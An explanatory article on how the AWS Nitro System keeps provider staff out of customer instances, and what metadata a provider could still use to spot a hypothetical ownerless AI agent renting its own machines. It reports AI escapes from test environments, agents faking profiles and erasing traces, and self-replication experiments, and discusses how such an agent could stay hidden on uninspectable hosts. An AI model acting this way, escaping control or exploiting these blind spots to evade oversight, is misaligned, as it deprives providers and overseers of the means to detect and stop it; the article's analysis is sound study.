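# Cloud designs that shut out the provider's own staff, and what they leave a provider able to learn about a suspected ownerless AI workload

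## What can a cloud provider ordinarily see inside a customer's machine?

Cloud providers rent out computers over a network. The provider owns the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps them running, while the customer pays for the hours used and can run almost anything on the rented machine. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Because the customer's files and programs are on the provider's hardware, the provider's staff could in principle read them, and on older designs it is mainly company policy that stops them.

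Some newer platforms, by contrast, have no mechanism that lets an operator (a member of the provider's staff, or an internal tool with authority to administer its servers) read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. The best documented of these no-operator-access designs is the AWS Nitro System, which according to AWS (2024) underlies all instances launched since the beginning of 2018 on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. Governments and regulated industries want this protection, but it covers every customer, including any the provider has reason to worry about. One such customer, still hypothetical, would be an AI agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions by itself) that rents its own computers and has no human responsible for it.

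### Hosts, instances and the privileged machine between them

The provider's physical server is called the host. Software called the hypervisor divides the host into virtual machines and keeps them apart. To its user, each virtual machine behaves like a computer with its own processor, memory and disk. The customer rents an instance, which is usually one virtual machine but sometimes the whole server.

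Most instructions in a virtual machine, such as adding two numbers, run directly on the physical processor without involving the hypervisor. Some instructions could disrupt the whole host, such as those that change the processor's control registers. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that the hardware diverts these to the hypervisor, which works out a permitted result and returns control to the virtual machine. The virtual machine then continues as if the processor had executed the instruction directly.

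A hypervisor of this kind can be quite small. Most of the software on a traditional host is there because virtual machines also need disks and network connections. Programs called device models imitate these for each virtual machine and pass the data on to the real hardware. Device models need a general-purpose operating system, which usually runs in a privileged virtual machine of its own next to the customers' machines. In Xen, an open-source hypervisor, this privileged machine is called "dom0"; in Microsoft's Hyper-V it is the root or parent partition. Early EC2 hosts had a dom0 running Amazon's version of Linux, and AWS later moved the software in dom0 out piece by piece, as AWS's *The Nitro System journey* recounts.

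An administrator can log in to dom0, much as on any Linux server, to replace a driver or find out why a disk has failed. Every block that a virtual machine writes to disk and every packet it sends goes through the device models, so software in dom0 can copy both. The administrator can also copy the virtual machine's memory. The management software does this when it moves a running virtual machine to another host, and Xen's standard tools include a command that writes the entire memory to a file for debugging. The customer would notice a short pause at most. An intruder who takes over dom0 gains the same powers.

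### Content, metadata and the three states of data

A dental practice might keep its patient records on a rented instance. The X-rays and treatment notes are customer content, which covers everything the customer stores or computes. The provider also has metadata, which is what it records in running the service. The metadata shows that the practice rents one mid-sized instance, pays by card, runs the instance on weekdays and sends a few gigabytes a day over the network. The provider could hardly bill the practice or route its traffic without metadata.

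For an AI agent, content includes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the prompts and the outputs. Metadata includes the type of instance and how heavily it is used. Metadata can reveal a good deal about a workload even without access to the content. For example, a machine that runs eight AI chips at full load for three weeks is probably not doing routine office work for a small business. It is much harder to tell from billing records whether anybody is directing the workload.

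Content also passes through three states, and protection differs between them. An X-ray stored on the practice's disk overnight is data at rest. While it travels to the dentist's screen, it is data in transit, and once a program on the instance opens it and holds it in memory, it is data in use. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. AWS tells customers who run SAP's business software on Nitro hosts that dedicated hardware does the encryption, although only the later generations can encrypt traffic between instances.

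Data in use is hard to protect because an ordinary processor can only compute on readable data. Unless the processor encrypts memory, the X-ray sits there unencrypted, often alongside the key that unlocks the disk. Anyone who can read the memory can bypass the disk encryption. The assurance that "your data is encrypted" is therefore little guide to what a provider can see, which depends largely on its access to memory.

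### AI agents that nobody owns

An ownerless AI workload is an AI agent running on rented computers with no person or organisation directing it or answering for it. Both conditions must hold, because plenty of software runs for months without direction while a company remains answerable for it.

The literature on ownerless AI is small and mostly legal and philosophical. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, starts with a program that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter, collects the fees and pays its own bills. If the record of who owned it were lost, the program would keep running as before. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a system that earns its own server costs, outlives its creator by years and then does some harm for which no responsible person can be found. A more speculative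 paper, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), treats such an agent's income and spending as a kind of metabolism. In its account, the agent goes bankrupt rather than dying, and anyone with a little money can revive it.

Leibo and colleagues group systems that have no owner with systems whose owner nobody can identify. That may be sensible for a court, since in both cases there is no one to sue. For a provider the two differ in practice, because a hidden owner may complain when the account stops working. At first, though, both would look like an account whose bills are paid but whose contact details reach no one.

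Fagan also proposes that ownership of untraceable code on a large provider's servers can go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. This assumes that somebody can gain such access. The provider would otherwise be the natural candidate, but it is poorly placed to do so on a host whose operators cannot read memory.

AI agents can already do parts of what an ownerless workload would require. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing capacity from a cloud provider. On eleven of its evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves onto those computers and staying there, and in December 2025 AISI thought them unlikely to succeed under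 real conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a later laboratory test, in May 2026, in which a model broke into other machines and installed working copies of itself. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. No ownerless case is on the public record. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no language model that had copied itself in this way outside a laboratory, and Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps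 near.

The lack of reports of ownerless AI agents is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a new computer virus, because a provider that cannot look inside an instance may have trouble recognising an ownerless agent it hosts.

The financial side of the problem does not require AI. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote a program that distributes openly licensed videos from a rented server and holds its own Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it applies fixed rules to its finances and may extend its lease, or rent a second server and copy itself there. When its lease has nearly run out, it sends its remaining money to the richest surviving copy and lets the lease lapse. The researchers ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin. With €10,000 and no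 income, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days.

A person still had to start the first server. The fleet is meant to run without a master, but whoever controls its code repository controls every server, because each one checks the repository every minute and installs any change it finds. Dogariu and Pouwelse mention a voting scheme, still in development, that would take over this role.

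### Leaving a test is not losing an owner

Most of the 2026 news about "rogue" AI was not about ownerless workloads. In July, two OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information that would help them complete the test, according to Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which AISI found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the traces.

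Both were serious failures of containment, but in each case a known organisation had set the agents to work and could be held to account for them. That is true whether or not the agents went rogue, which some experts deny. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security.

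An escape could lead to an ownerless workload. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay an AI system that contacts a cloud provider and moves onto hardware its developer does not control. The system either pays for the service itself or hides in the account of a customer who has not noticed it. In the second case, the provider has a customer it can call.

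John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected in the same article that the most capable models need massive data centres and that few places could host them. This is a good reason to doubt that a leading model could move its own weights from one rented machine to another. It applies less to an agent built on a smaller model, and hardly at all to one that keeps only its controlling program on a cheap instance and pays another company for the model's answers.

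### A rule, a record, or no means at all

A provider that suspected one of its instances was running such an agent would want to look inside. The obstacles to doing so vary greatly between platforms.

The only barrier that keeps a provider's staff from reading customer content may be a contract, an internal policy or a law that forbids it or permits it only for listed purposes. On a traditional host, adopting such a rule does not change what an administrator's login can access. The rule holds because employees obey it and employers punish those who don't. If it has an exception for suspected abuse, an investigator can be reading memory the same day.

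On other platforms, operators can still reach customer content, but the system logs each access. Some services let the customer see this log, which is known as an access transparency log. Logging deters staff who don't want to be found out, and a customer who sees the log can object afterwards. An ownerless workload would have no human customer to object, but the agent itself might read the log and learn that it was being investigated.

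The remaining possibility is that operators have no means of looking, which AWS claims is true of Nitro. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, there is no mechanism for any person or system, including staff with the highest privileges, to log in to a host, read an instance's memory, or access data on its local storage or encrypted volumes. Operators maintain the host through an administrative API with a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS logs every use of these commands.

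"No means" describes a system as it stands on a given day. The provider designed that system and writes its updates, so it might be able to build a way in that does not exist now. Compared with using an existing login, this would take engineering effort and time, more people would know of it, and it might not reach an instance that is already running. Whether the provider is allowed to look, whether it can look today, and whether it could look after changing its system are therefore separate questions. Even on a host that no operator can enter, the provider still has metadata showing which account rents the instance, how the bills get paid and how much traffic leaves the machine.

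## How does the AWS Nitro System remove staff access?

On a traditional host, an administrator's power comes mostly from dom0, a privileged virtual machine that runs beside the customers' virtual machines. AWS removed dom0 starting with the C5 instance type in 2017. It moved the work of dom0's device models onto separate hardware and kept only a small hypervisor, based on the open-source KVM, on the host's main processor.

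Removing dom0 does not by itself keep staff out, because AWS could have built a login into the parts that now start instances, connect disks and install updates. Staff access depends on which commands those parts accept and who can change their software.

### Nitro Cards

The customer's programs run on the host's main board, which holds the memory and an Intel, AMD or AWS-designed Graviton processor. The host also has one or more Nitro Cards, small computers with their own processors, memory and firmware (the built-in software that runs a piece of hardware). According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards usually share a case and power supply with the main board. They connect to it through PCIe, the standard fast link between computer parts, and are otherwise separate from it.

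Most of the cards do work that device models used to do. One card handles the instance's network traffic, and another handles the drives inside the server. A third handles Elastic Block Store (EBS), a service that rents out disks, called volumes, which an instance reaches over the network. An EBS volume appears to the instance as an ordinary solid-state drive. When the instance writes to an encrypted volume, the card encrypts the data and sends it to AWS's storage servers.

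The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off. AWS states that neither its operators nor programs on the main board can read that memory. For drives inside the server, the card generates the key and never releases it, according to *Security Benefits of the Nitro Architecture*, the consultant de Ruiter's summary of a 2019 AWS talk. When the customer gives up the drive, the card deletes the key, which makes the data left on the drive unreadable.

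The dental practice's X-ray is still readable when it reaches the card, because the card does the encrypting. AWS's hardware therefore handles readable content, and the customer relies on staff having no way to get it out of the card. Customers who would rather not rely on this can have the instance's own operating system encrypt files before they reach the card, an option that AWS's *Putting the pieces together* mentions.

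The main card, the Nitro Controller, manages the other cards and the hypervisor. It is also the only gateway between the host and the control plane, the AWS services that create, change and delete instances and disks on request. Some Nitro components run their own operating system, and AWS has disabled remote login on those, according to de Ruiter.

### Verified start-up and the Nitro Security Chip

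An operator who cannot log in to a host might still gain access by tampering with its firmware, which runs before any other software and can undermine everything that starts later. AWS therefore checks the firmware at every start and blocks unauthorised changes in between. Both safeguards depend on the Nitro Security Chip, a component on the main board controlled by the Nitro Controller.

When a host powers on, the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset so that they cannot execute anything. The Controller starts first. Code fixed permanently in its chip checks the first piece of firmware, and the checks then extend to later pieces. A trusted platform module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip that stores secrets, protects the keys to the rest of the software. If any of the firmware has changed, that software stays encrypted and the host goes out of service before a customer can use it.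 Otherwise, the Controller checks the main board's firmware before the Security Chip lets the main processors start.

While the host is running, the Security Chip sits between the main processors and the storage that holds the firmware, and AWS blocks write access to that storage in hardware. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, even after its main operating system has crashed. On Nitro hosts that have one, the controller communicates with the cards over a private connection, and the Security Chip can block the controller's link to the main processors.

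These checks ensure that a host runs only firmware AWS has approved. They do not limit what AWS can approve, so they protect customers much better against a rogue employee than against a decision by the company.

### A hypervisor without a login

The Nitro Hypervisor has few duties. It divides the main board's memory and processor cores among the virtual machines, starts and stops those machines on the Controller's command, and assigns each one a share of the devices on the cards. Because one card can appear as many separate devices, data moves directly between a virtual machine and the card.

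AWS built the Nitro System without most of what an administrator would need to inspect a machine. The hypervisor has no networking software, so nobody can connect to it from another machine. It has no shell (the program that accepts typed commands) and no general-purpose file system for storing tools or copied data. It also has no interactive debugging interface, as the AWS engineer Wilson said in a 2026 talk, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. Nitro has no equivalent of the Linux "root" user, who can do anything on a machine, according to Liguori, also an AWS engineer, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

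The hypervisor is the most sensitive software on the main board because it controls the hardware settings that determine which memory belongs to which instance. On hosts with the newer Graviton5 processors, AWS has confined this power to a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it, as Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

Some features have to copy an instance's memory. Hibernation, for example, saves the memory to disk so that the instance can later resume where it stopped. On Nitro, dedicated programs handle hibernation and snapshots, and AWS states that these programs encrypt the memory end to end so that operators cannot decrypt it.

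### Attaching an encrypted disk, step by step

Suppose the dental practice keeps its older X-rays on an encrypted EBS volume and wants to attach that volume to an instance that is already running. A data key encrypts the volume's contents, and a second key, the KMS key, encrypts the data key. The KMS key never leaves AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). When the practice created the volume, KMS generated the data key and encrypted it, and EBS stored the encrypted copy with the volume, as AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes. AWS lists KMS, like EC2, among the services whose operators have no technical means of reading customer data.

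The practice's computer administrator sends EC2 a request to attach the volume. EC2 checks the administrator's identity and permissions. The control plane then reserves a device on the host's EBS card and sends the Nitro Controller the volume's network location. Several services share this work, and each can call only the Controller commands it needs.

Next, the control plane sends the encrypted data key to KMS, together with a public key belonging to this particular host. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Before decrypting the data key, KMS requires evidence that the practice has authorised it. AWS provides this evidence through Forward Access Sessions, a mechanism that passes cryptographic proof of the customer's recent request from one AWS service to the next. Without such a request, Nitro cannot get KMS to decrypt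 the key.

KMS then decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the host's public key, and sends it to the host over an encrypted connection. The matching private key exists only on that host's Nitro Card. The card decrypts the data key and keeps it in volatile memory while the volume is attached.

Finally, the Controller instructs the hypervisor to assign the new device to the practice's instance, and a new drive appears in the instance's operating system. From then on, the card encrypts every block with AES-256, a standard cipher, before sending it to the storage servers. When the practice detaches the volume, EBS removes the data key from the card.

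The table follows the data key through these stages. What operators can see follows from which parts of the system handle each message.

| Stage | Where the data key is readable | What operators can see |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in storage | Nowhere | Encrypted blocks, the encrypted data key, the volume's size and account |
| Customer asks to attach it | Nowhere | Which account asked, for which volume and instance, and when |
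| KMS decrypts the data key | Inside KMS, briefly | That KMS received a request for this volume |
| Data key travels to the host | Nowhere | An encrypted message |
| Volume in use | In the memory of one Nitro Card | Encrypted blocks and the amount of data moving |
| Volume detached | Nowhere | The same as for a volume in storage |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about where the readable data key is held. The KMS guide places it in "hypervisor memory", which would put it on the main board with the customers' virtual machines. The more detailed security paper and the EBS guide place it in the Nitro hardware. The KMS wording probably dates from older hosts, where the hypervisor side did the encrypting.

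The arrangement also depends on KMS receiving the right public key. Someone who could substitute their own public key while a customer was attaching a volume would get back a data key they could decrypt. AWS does not explain in its walk-through how KMS confirms that a public key belongs to a genuine production host.

For an investigator at AWS, the important step is the proof of a recent customer request. On a platform where the provider can use the disk keys freely, the investigator could attach a suspect's volume to another machine and read it there. On Nitro hosts, the suspect account would have to request the attachment. This check is on the account's credentials and does not establish that a human is using them. An AI agent that held the credentials could attach and detach its own encrypted volumes as easily as the dental practice does.

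Disabling the KMS key would not stop a running machine either. The card already has the data key and keeps using it, so the instance is unaffected until somebody detaches the volume and tries to reattach it, which will fail.

Encryption of EBS volumes is optional. Customers can turn it on for all new volumes in an account, but an existing unencrypted volume stays that way unless the customer copies its data to a new, encrypted one. AWS's claim that operators cannot read EBS storage applies only to encrypted volumes, so it would not cover the storage of a careless agent that left encryption off. AWS's claim about operator access to memory would still apply.

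### Components that wait for commands

In normal operation, no component of a Nitro host initiates contact with the systems that manage it. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel, carries them out and returns the results. The Controller also waits for authenticated commands from the control plane. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how this applies even to information that most servers would send unprompted. The Controller logs the commands it receives and collects measurements of the instances' activity, but it sends these only when the control plane requests them, which it does at regular intervals.

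An ordinary server regularly sends out logs, status reports and requests for updates, so an intruder's messages can go unnoticed among them. On a Nitro host, any attempt by the hypervisor or the Controller to open an outgoing connection points to a fault or a break-in, and AWS has set up EC2 to block it and alert staff. This also makes secret monitoring harder to add, because a hidden program that copied a customer's memory and sent it to an investigator would trigger the alert. To avoid that, the program would have to return the copy in reply to a command, and AWS has built no command for this.

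An AI agent that used a flaw to break out of its virtual machine and take control of the hypervisor would have no network connection there, and an attempt to reach the Nitro Cards would probably raise an alarm. AWS thinks it would very likely detect and block such an escape, but this is the company's own estimate for an event it describes as very unlikely. The provider could learn something about the workload from such an alarm that it couldn't learn from billing records, but an agent that stayed inside its instance and paid its bills would never set one off.

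### What operators can command

When a host needs maintenance, operators can use only the administrative APIs. AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review this part of the design. The review, published in French as *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), relied on interviews with AWS's engineers and documents that AWS supplied.

To issue a command, an operator needs a token, a piece of data that identifies the operator and specifies what they may do. The token works only for the machines it was issued for. It expires quickly, so a stolen token soon becomes useless, but AWS made it last long enough for operators to keep working through an outage of the service that issues tokens. Tokens are based on a list of which groups of operators may use which commands on which sets of machines. Changes to the list go through the same peer review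 as changes to the software.

Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. The hosts also independently check the operator's authorisation before acting on a command. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS designed the system so that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. The design limits disruption, but an operator may still be able to interrupt a customer's work, though not read it.

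The system logs every request, including those it refuses. Software continuously monitors the log and alerts staff to sensitive commands and unusual patterns. AWS's "red team", employees who simulate attacks, regularly tests whether this works. Staff don't share accounts, so each action can be traced to a named person. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person.

According to Redford and Kuan, the commands return no customer content, and they also cannot move it somewhere that people could read it or weaken the protections around it. Without those last two limits, an operator might have combined two harmless-looking commands, one that switched off a disk's encryption and another that copied the disk elsewhere.

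These controls apply to commands that arrive over the network. To control physical access, AWS uses guards, cameras, repeated identity checks, escorts for visitors and a log of who enters, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. A technician who removed a drive holding an encrypted volume would have only encrypted blocks, and cutting the power would erase the keys in the cards. Someone with special equipment could instead try to read the memory chips of a running server, so AWS encrypts memory on many instance types.

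### Signed software and the ban on exceptions

No existing command can read an instance's memory, so an investigator would need new software to do it. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how software gets onto a host. At least one other engineer or stakeholder reviews every change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a special reviewers' programme. For significant changes, the EC2 engineers and AWS's independent security team each conduct a security review. The change must then pass automated tests that nobody can skip.

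If it passes, an automated pipeline builds the software and signs it with a private key. The signature lets a host confirm that the software came from the pipeline and hasn't been altered since. People have no direct access to the private key, and the pipeline logs each use. A separate deployment system then installs the new version in waves across AWS's data centres and reverses the update if hosts behave oddly. Hosts accept software only by this route, so an engineer cannot copy a program onto a host by hand.

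Nitro's design rules out what would be an investigator's simplest tool, a special version of the hypervisor installed temporarily on one host. Redford and Kuan report that the design prohibits customising an instance with one-off patches or software builds, and prohibits emergency procedures that bypass or remove the safeguards. Nitro therefore has no "break-glass" login, which many organisations keep for when normal access fails and which an investigator with a good enough reason could otherwise ask to use. The design also prohibits unlogged activity and moving a customer's data to another instance or environment.

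AWS currently cannot read a single suspect's memory without involving several teams and leaving records. It would have to either add the capability to the ordinary software and take it through review, signing and rollout, or change the deployment process to allow exceptions. The first option would also weaken protection for every customer whose host received the update, including the hospitals and banks that chose Nitro because staff could not see their data.

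This obstacle is organisational as well as technical, and AWS controls both parts. If AWS decided to make such a change, it might not have to restart the suspect instance. Nitro can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, with an effect that AWS calls nearly imperceptible, and it can update the firmware on the cards in a similar way. AWS built live updating to deliver security fixes without downtime and describes no other use for it. But the same mechanism could in principle install software that reads a running instance's memory, and the customer might not notice. On Graviton5 hosts, AWS would also have to alter the Isolation Engine.

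### Bare-metal instances and AI chips

On a bare-metal instance, the customer rents the entire main board and there is no hypervisor. The Controller can still start, stop and reset the machine through the Security Chip and its private connection to the baseboard management controller. The cards still provide the same disks and networks. Attaching the disk in the dental practice's case would differ only in the last step, when the card would signal the new drive directly to the processor. AWS also offers Apple's Mac mini computers as bare-metal instances, each connected by a Thunderbolt cable to a Nitro Controller in the same enclosure.

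The Security Chip matters most on bare-metal machines, where the customer has full control of the processors. Without the chip, a customer could rewrite the firmware to attack the next customer.

A bare-metal customer has to trust less AWS software, because no hypervisor runs on the same processor as the customer's programs. Changing the hypervisor therefore wouldn't help an investigator, and AWS would have to change the firmware of the main board or the Nitro cards instead. The EBS card would be the obvious one to try first, because it holds the data key and handles the disk's contents before they are encrypted. Changing its firmware would expose what the customer stores on an encrypted volume, but not necessarily what the customer keeps in memory.

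Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or other AI accelerators. The hypervisor assigns these devices to an instance, which then exchanges data with them directly. AWS claims that no operator has a mechanism to read the data a customer sends to these devices. In a separate post on generative AI, AWS names the instances with its own Inferentia and Trainium chips and several GPU instance families, including P4, P5, G5 and G6.

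AWS makes the same claim for much larger machines. A P6-B200 instance has eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with a total of 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory. At one byte per weight, that is enough for a model with a trillion weights and its working data. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* promises that nobody at AWS can access the workloads on the instance. A customer can therefore run a very large model on a single rented machine where AWS operators cannot read the model, its prompts or its answers.

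### Debugging without access

AWS acknowledges that the design makes some faults harder to debug. Engineers cannot log in to a production Nitro host to examine its memory and watch its programs run, and AWS reports that subtle faults occasionally arise which its operators cannot debug in place. AWS then works with the affected customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate hardware reserved for debugging. AWS concedes that this is less convenient but considers it better for customers, and says that it has to test the system more thoroughly before release as a result.

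The debugging hardware does not give staff access to production. According to Redford and Kuan, Nitro components and the environments they run in both check where a component belongs, so nobody can move a component between environments. An investigator could not take a card from the debugging laboratory and plug it into the host running a suspected workload.

Customers can investigate faults inside an instance themselves by reading its startup messages or connecting through a serial console, a simple text link that works even when the instance's network is down. In describing this feature, AWS does not specify whether its staff can see those messages. An agent that printed its plans to the console might reveal more than its designers intended, but a provider could hardly rely on that.

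AWS needs the customer's cooperation to reproduce a fault on the debugging hardware. The dental practice could ask AWS for help, set up its software on the separate machine and load it with invented patient records. An ownerless workload has no person to make that request, and an agent that wanted to avoid attention would have little reason to make it.

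## How good is the evidence that Nitro works as AWS says?

Customers cannot confirm AWS's account of Nitro by using it, because from inside a rented instance a host with no staff login looks the same as a host with a hidden one. Most of the published detail comes from AWS. NCC Group published a review of the design in 2023, and since late 2025 AWS's researchers have described mathematical proofs about one small part of the hypervisor. The review and the proofs cover different parts of the system, and neither covers software that AWS has not yet written.

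### NCC Group's review

AWS engaged NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and the report came out in May 2023, according to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*. AWS also supplied the seven claims that NCC assessed, all of which concern hosts in production:

1. No employee of the provider can log in to a host.
2. No administrative API can reach customer content on a host.
3. No employee can reach customer content on a host's own drives or on encrypted EBS volumes.
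4. No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Using an administrative API always requires authentication and authorisation.
6. The system always logs such use.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

Redford and Kuan conclude that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. As a matter of design, they "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" them, in the English wording Liguori quotes.

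The list does not mention memory. Liguori said when announcing the review that nobody can read an instance's memory, but NCC tested this only indirectly, through the claims about logins, commands and signed software. It is reasonable to infer from those claims that memory is protected, since an employee with no login, no suitable command and no way to install a program has no obvious route to it. But the inference also relies on the hypervisor working properly, and NCC did not assess the hypervisor.

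NCC's consultants interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read design documents. The discussions took several weeks, with planning and further review spread over some months. The internal documents stayed on an AWS system, and NCC made no copies. The consultants ran no hands-on tests and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any particular component.

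Their scope covered the administrative APIs, the people allowed to use them, and how AWS develops and deploys the software behind them. It excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and their software, the physical security of the data centres, and any general assessment of the services that control EC2.

The consultants would have had a good chance of finding any serious flaw in AWS's design, such as an emergency login or a command that copied a disk to somewhere staff could read it. They would have had almost no chance of finding a debugging port that an engineer had forgotten to disable on a card, because they did not look at the cards.

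Redford and Kuan say they cannot attest that AWS's information was accurate, or that the real system matches the design. AWS's payment for the review is probably a smaller worry than NCC's dependence on AWS for its facts, because companies often pay for their own security reviews and a consultancy has a reputation to lose. The review is good evidence that the design, as AWS's engineers described it, would keep staff out, but much weaker evidence that every host follows that design.

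Redford and Kuan also write that there is no way to activate or deploy a login mechanism on a host. This must refer to what employees could do under the procedures of early 2023, because the report gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or someone compels it to make them. The statement therefore leaves open whether AWS could add a login mechanism by changing those procedures.

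The hardware has also changed since then. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS introduced a seventh generation of Nitro Cards, with four times the network bandwidth of the sixth. AWS still describes the same design principles, so much of NCC's reasoning may still apply, but no newer outside review has replaced NCC's report. A slide in Wilson's 2026 talk lists that report as "independent validation" alongside three documents from AWS itself, two whitepapers and its service terms.

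### A small component that guards memory

In many hypervisors, the whole program can read every customer's memory, so a flaw almost anywhere in it could expose that memory. On Graviton5 hosts, only the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS wrote in the programming language Rust, has that access. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the Engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the "stage two" translation tables.

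These tables determine which memory an instance can reach. When a program in an instance uses a memory address, the processor translates it in two steps. The instance's own operating system controls the first step. The second step, which the instance cannot control, turns the result into a physical location in the host's memory chips. If a location is not in an instance's stage-two table, the instance has no address that leads to it.

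The rest of the hypervisor still controls which instances start, how much memory each one gets and when each one runs, but it can no longer access their memory directly. To start the dental practice's instance, it must send the Engine a series of requests, called hypercalls, to create a virtual machine, assign it memory and so on. The Engine checks each request before acting on it. It also wipes memory before reusing it, so the practice's patient records do not appear in the next customer's instance.

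Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to the "separation kernel", a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981. A separation kernel keeps compartments of a computer apart and leaves every other decision to other software. Because it does so little, it can be small enough for people to prove things about it. The original Nitro Hypervisor was harder to verify because it also contained device drivers and business logic, and AWS had not designed it to be formally verified.

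According to Saidi, the Engine is the only component of the system that mediates access to customer data. This is true of the memory, processor registers and devices that the hypervisor manages on the main board, but not of the EBS card, which handles the practice's X-rays before encrypting them. NCC left the cards out of its review, and the proofs about the Engine do not cover them, so customers have only AWS's description of that part of the system.

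### What AWS proved

A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model of the program allows, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. AWS wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People supply the argument, with some automated help, and the software checks that each step follows logically. To make the proofs manageable, the engineers wrote the Engine in a version of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about.

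The first result is functional correctness, which means that the code does what its specification requires. The specification gives each operation a contract, which sets the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the Engine a request to switch it on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the Engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

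To prove that code satisfies its contract, AWS's researchers calculate the minimum that must be true before the code runs for it to work, then show that the contract guarantees it. Suppose a line of code adds x and y and stores the sum in eight bits, which can hold numbers up to 255. The line works only if x + y is at most 255. If the contract guarantees that neither number exceeds 100, the sum is at most 200 and the line is safe. The researchers have to do the same for every line they verify, and most lines are more complicated.

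Their contracts also require that each operation finishes. Together with the other conditions, this rules out errors that would stop the program partway. It also gives memory safety, meaning the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, are among the most common ways for attackers to take over a program.

A program can meet these conditions and still leak secrets if the specification allows it. AWS therefore proved confidentiality separately, as a property called noninterference. This property means that if two states of a system look the same to an observer who cannot see its private data, the states that follow after one step must also look the same to that observer.

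Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, A and B. Each has one public register and one private register, and the observer can see only the public one. In the table, both machines start with 0 in the public register and differ only in the private one.

| | Machine A (public, private) | Machine B (public, private) | Can the observer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
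| After a program that sets public to 1 only if private is 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| After a program that always sets public to 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | No |

The conditional program never copies the private register, but an observer who knows the program and sees a 1 in the public register can infer that the private register also holds a 1. The program that always writes 1 reveals nothing about the private register, because the result is the same whatever the private value is.

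For the dental practice, the private register corresponds to an X-ray open in memory, and the observer could be another customer's instance. Chong, Dockins and colleagues define the observer broadly, as someone monitoring the system's actions. Their property has exceptions, since an instance that never let anything out would be useless. The specification lists the permitted flows of information, and the proof shows that nothing else gets out.

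The fourth property, integrity, means that an operation on one virtual machine must not change the private state of any other, so no other customer's instance could alter the X-ray.

None of this hides metadata. The rest of the hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules processors, so it has to track how much memory an instance has and when it is running. An investigator trying to recognise an AI agent by its pattern of use would have as much information as before.

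### How much the proofs cover

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and by mid-2026 they had grown to about 330,000. The line count is a poor measure of how secure the Engine is because, as Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* points out, much of the text describes the Graviton5 processor, the code and the properties to prove. *Isabelle/HOL* also reports that an ordinary laptop could check a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour, so anyone who had the files could easily repeat the check.

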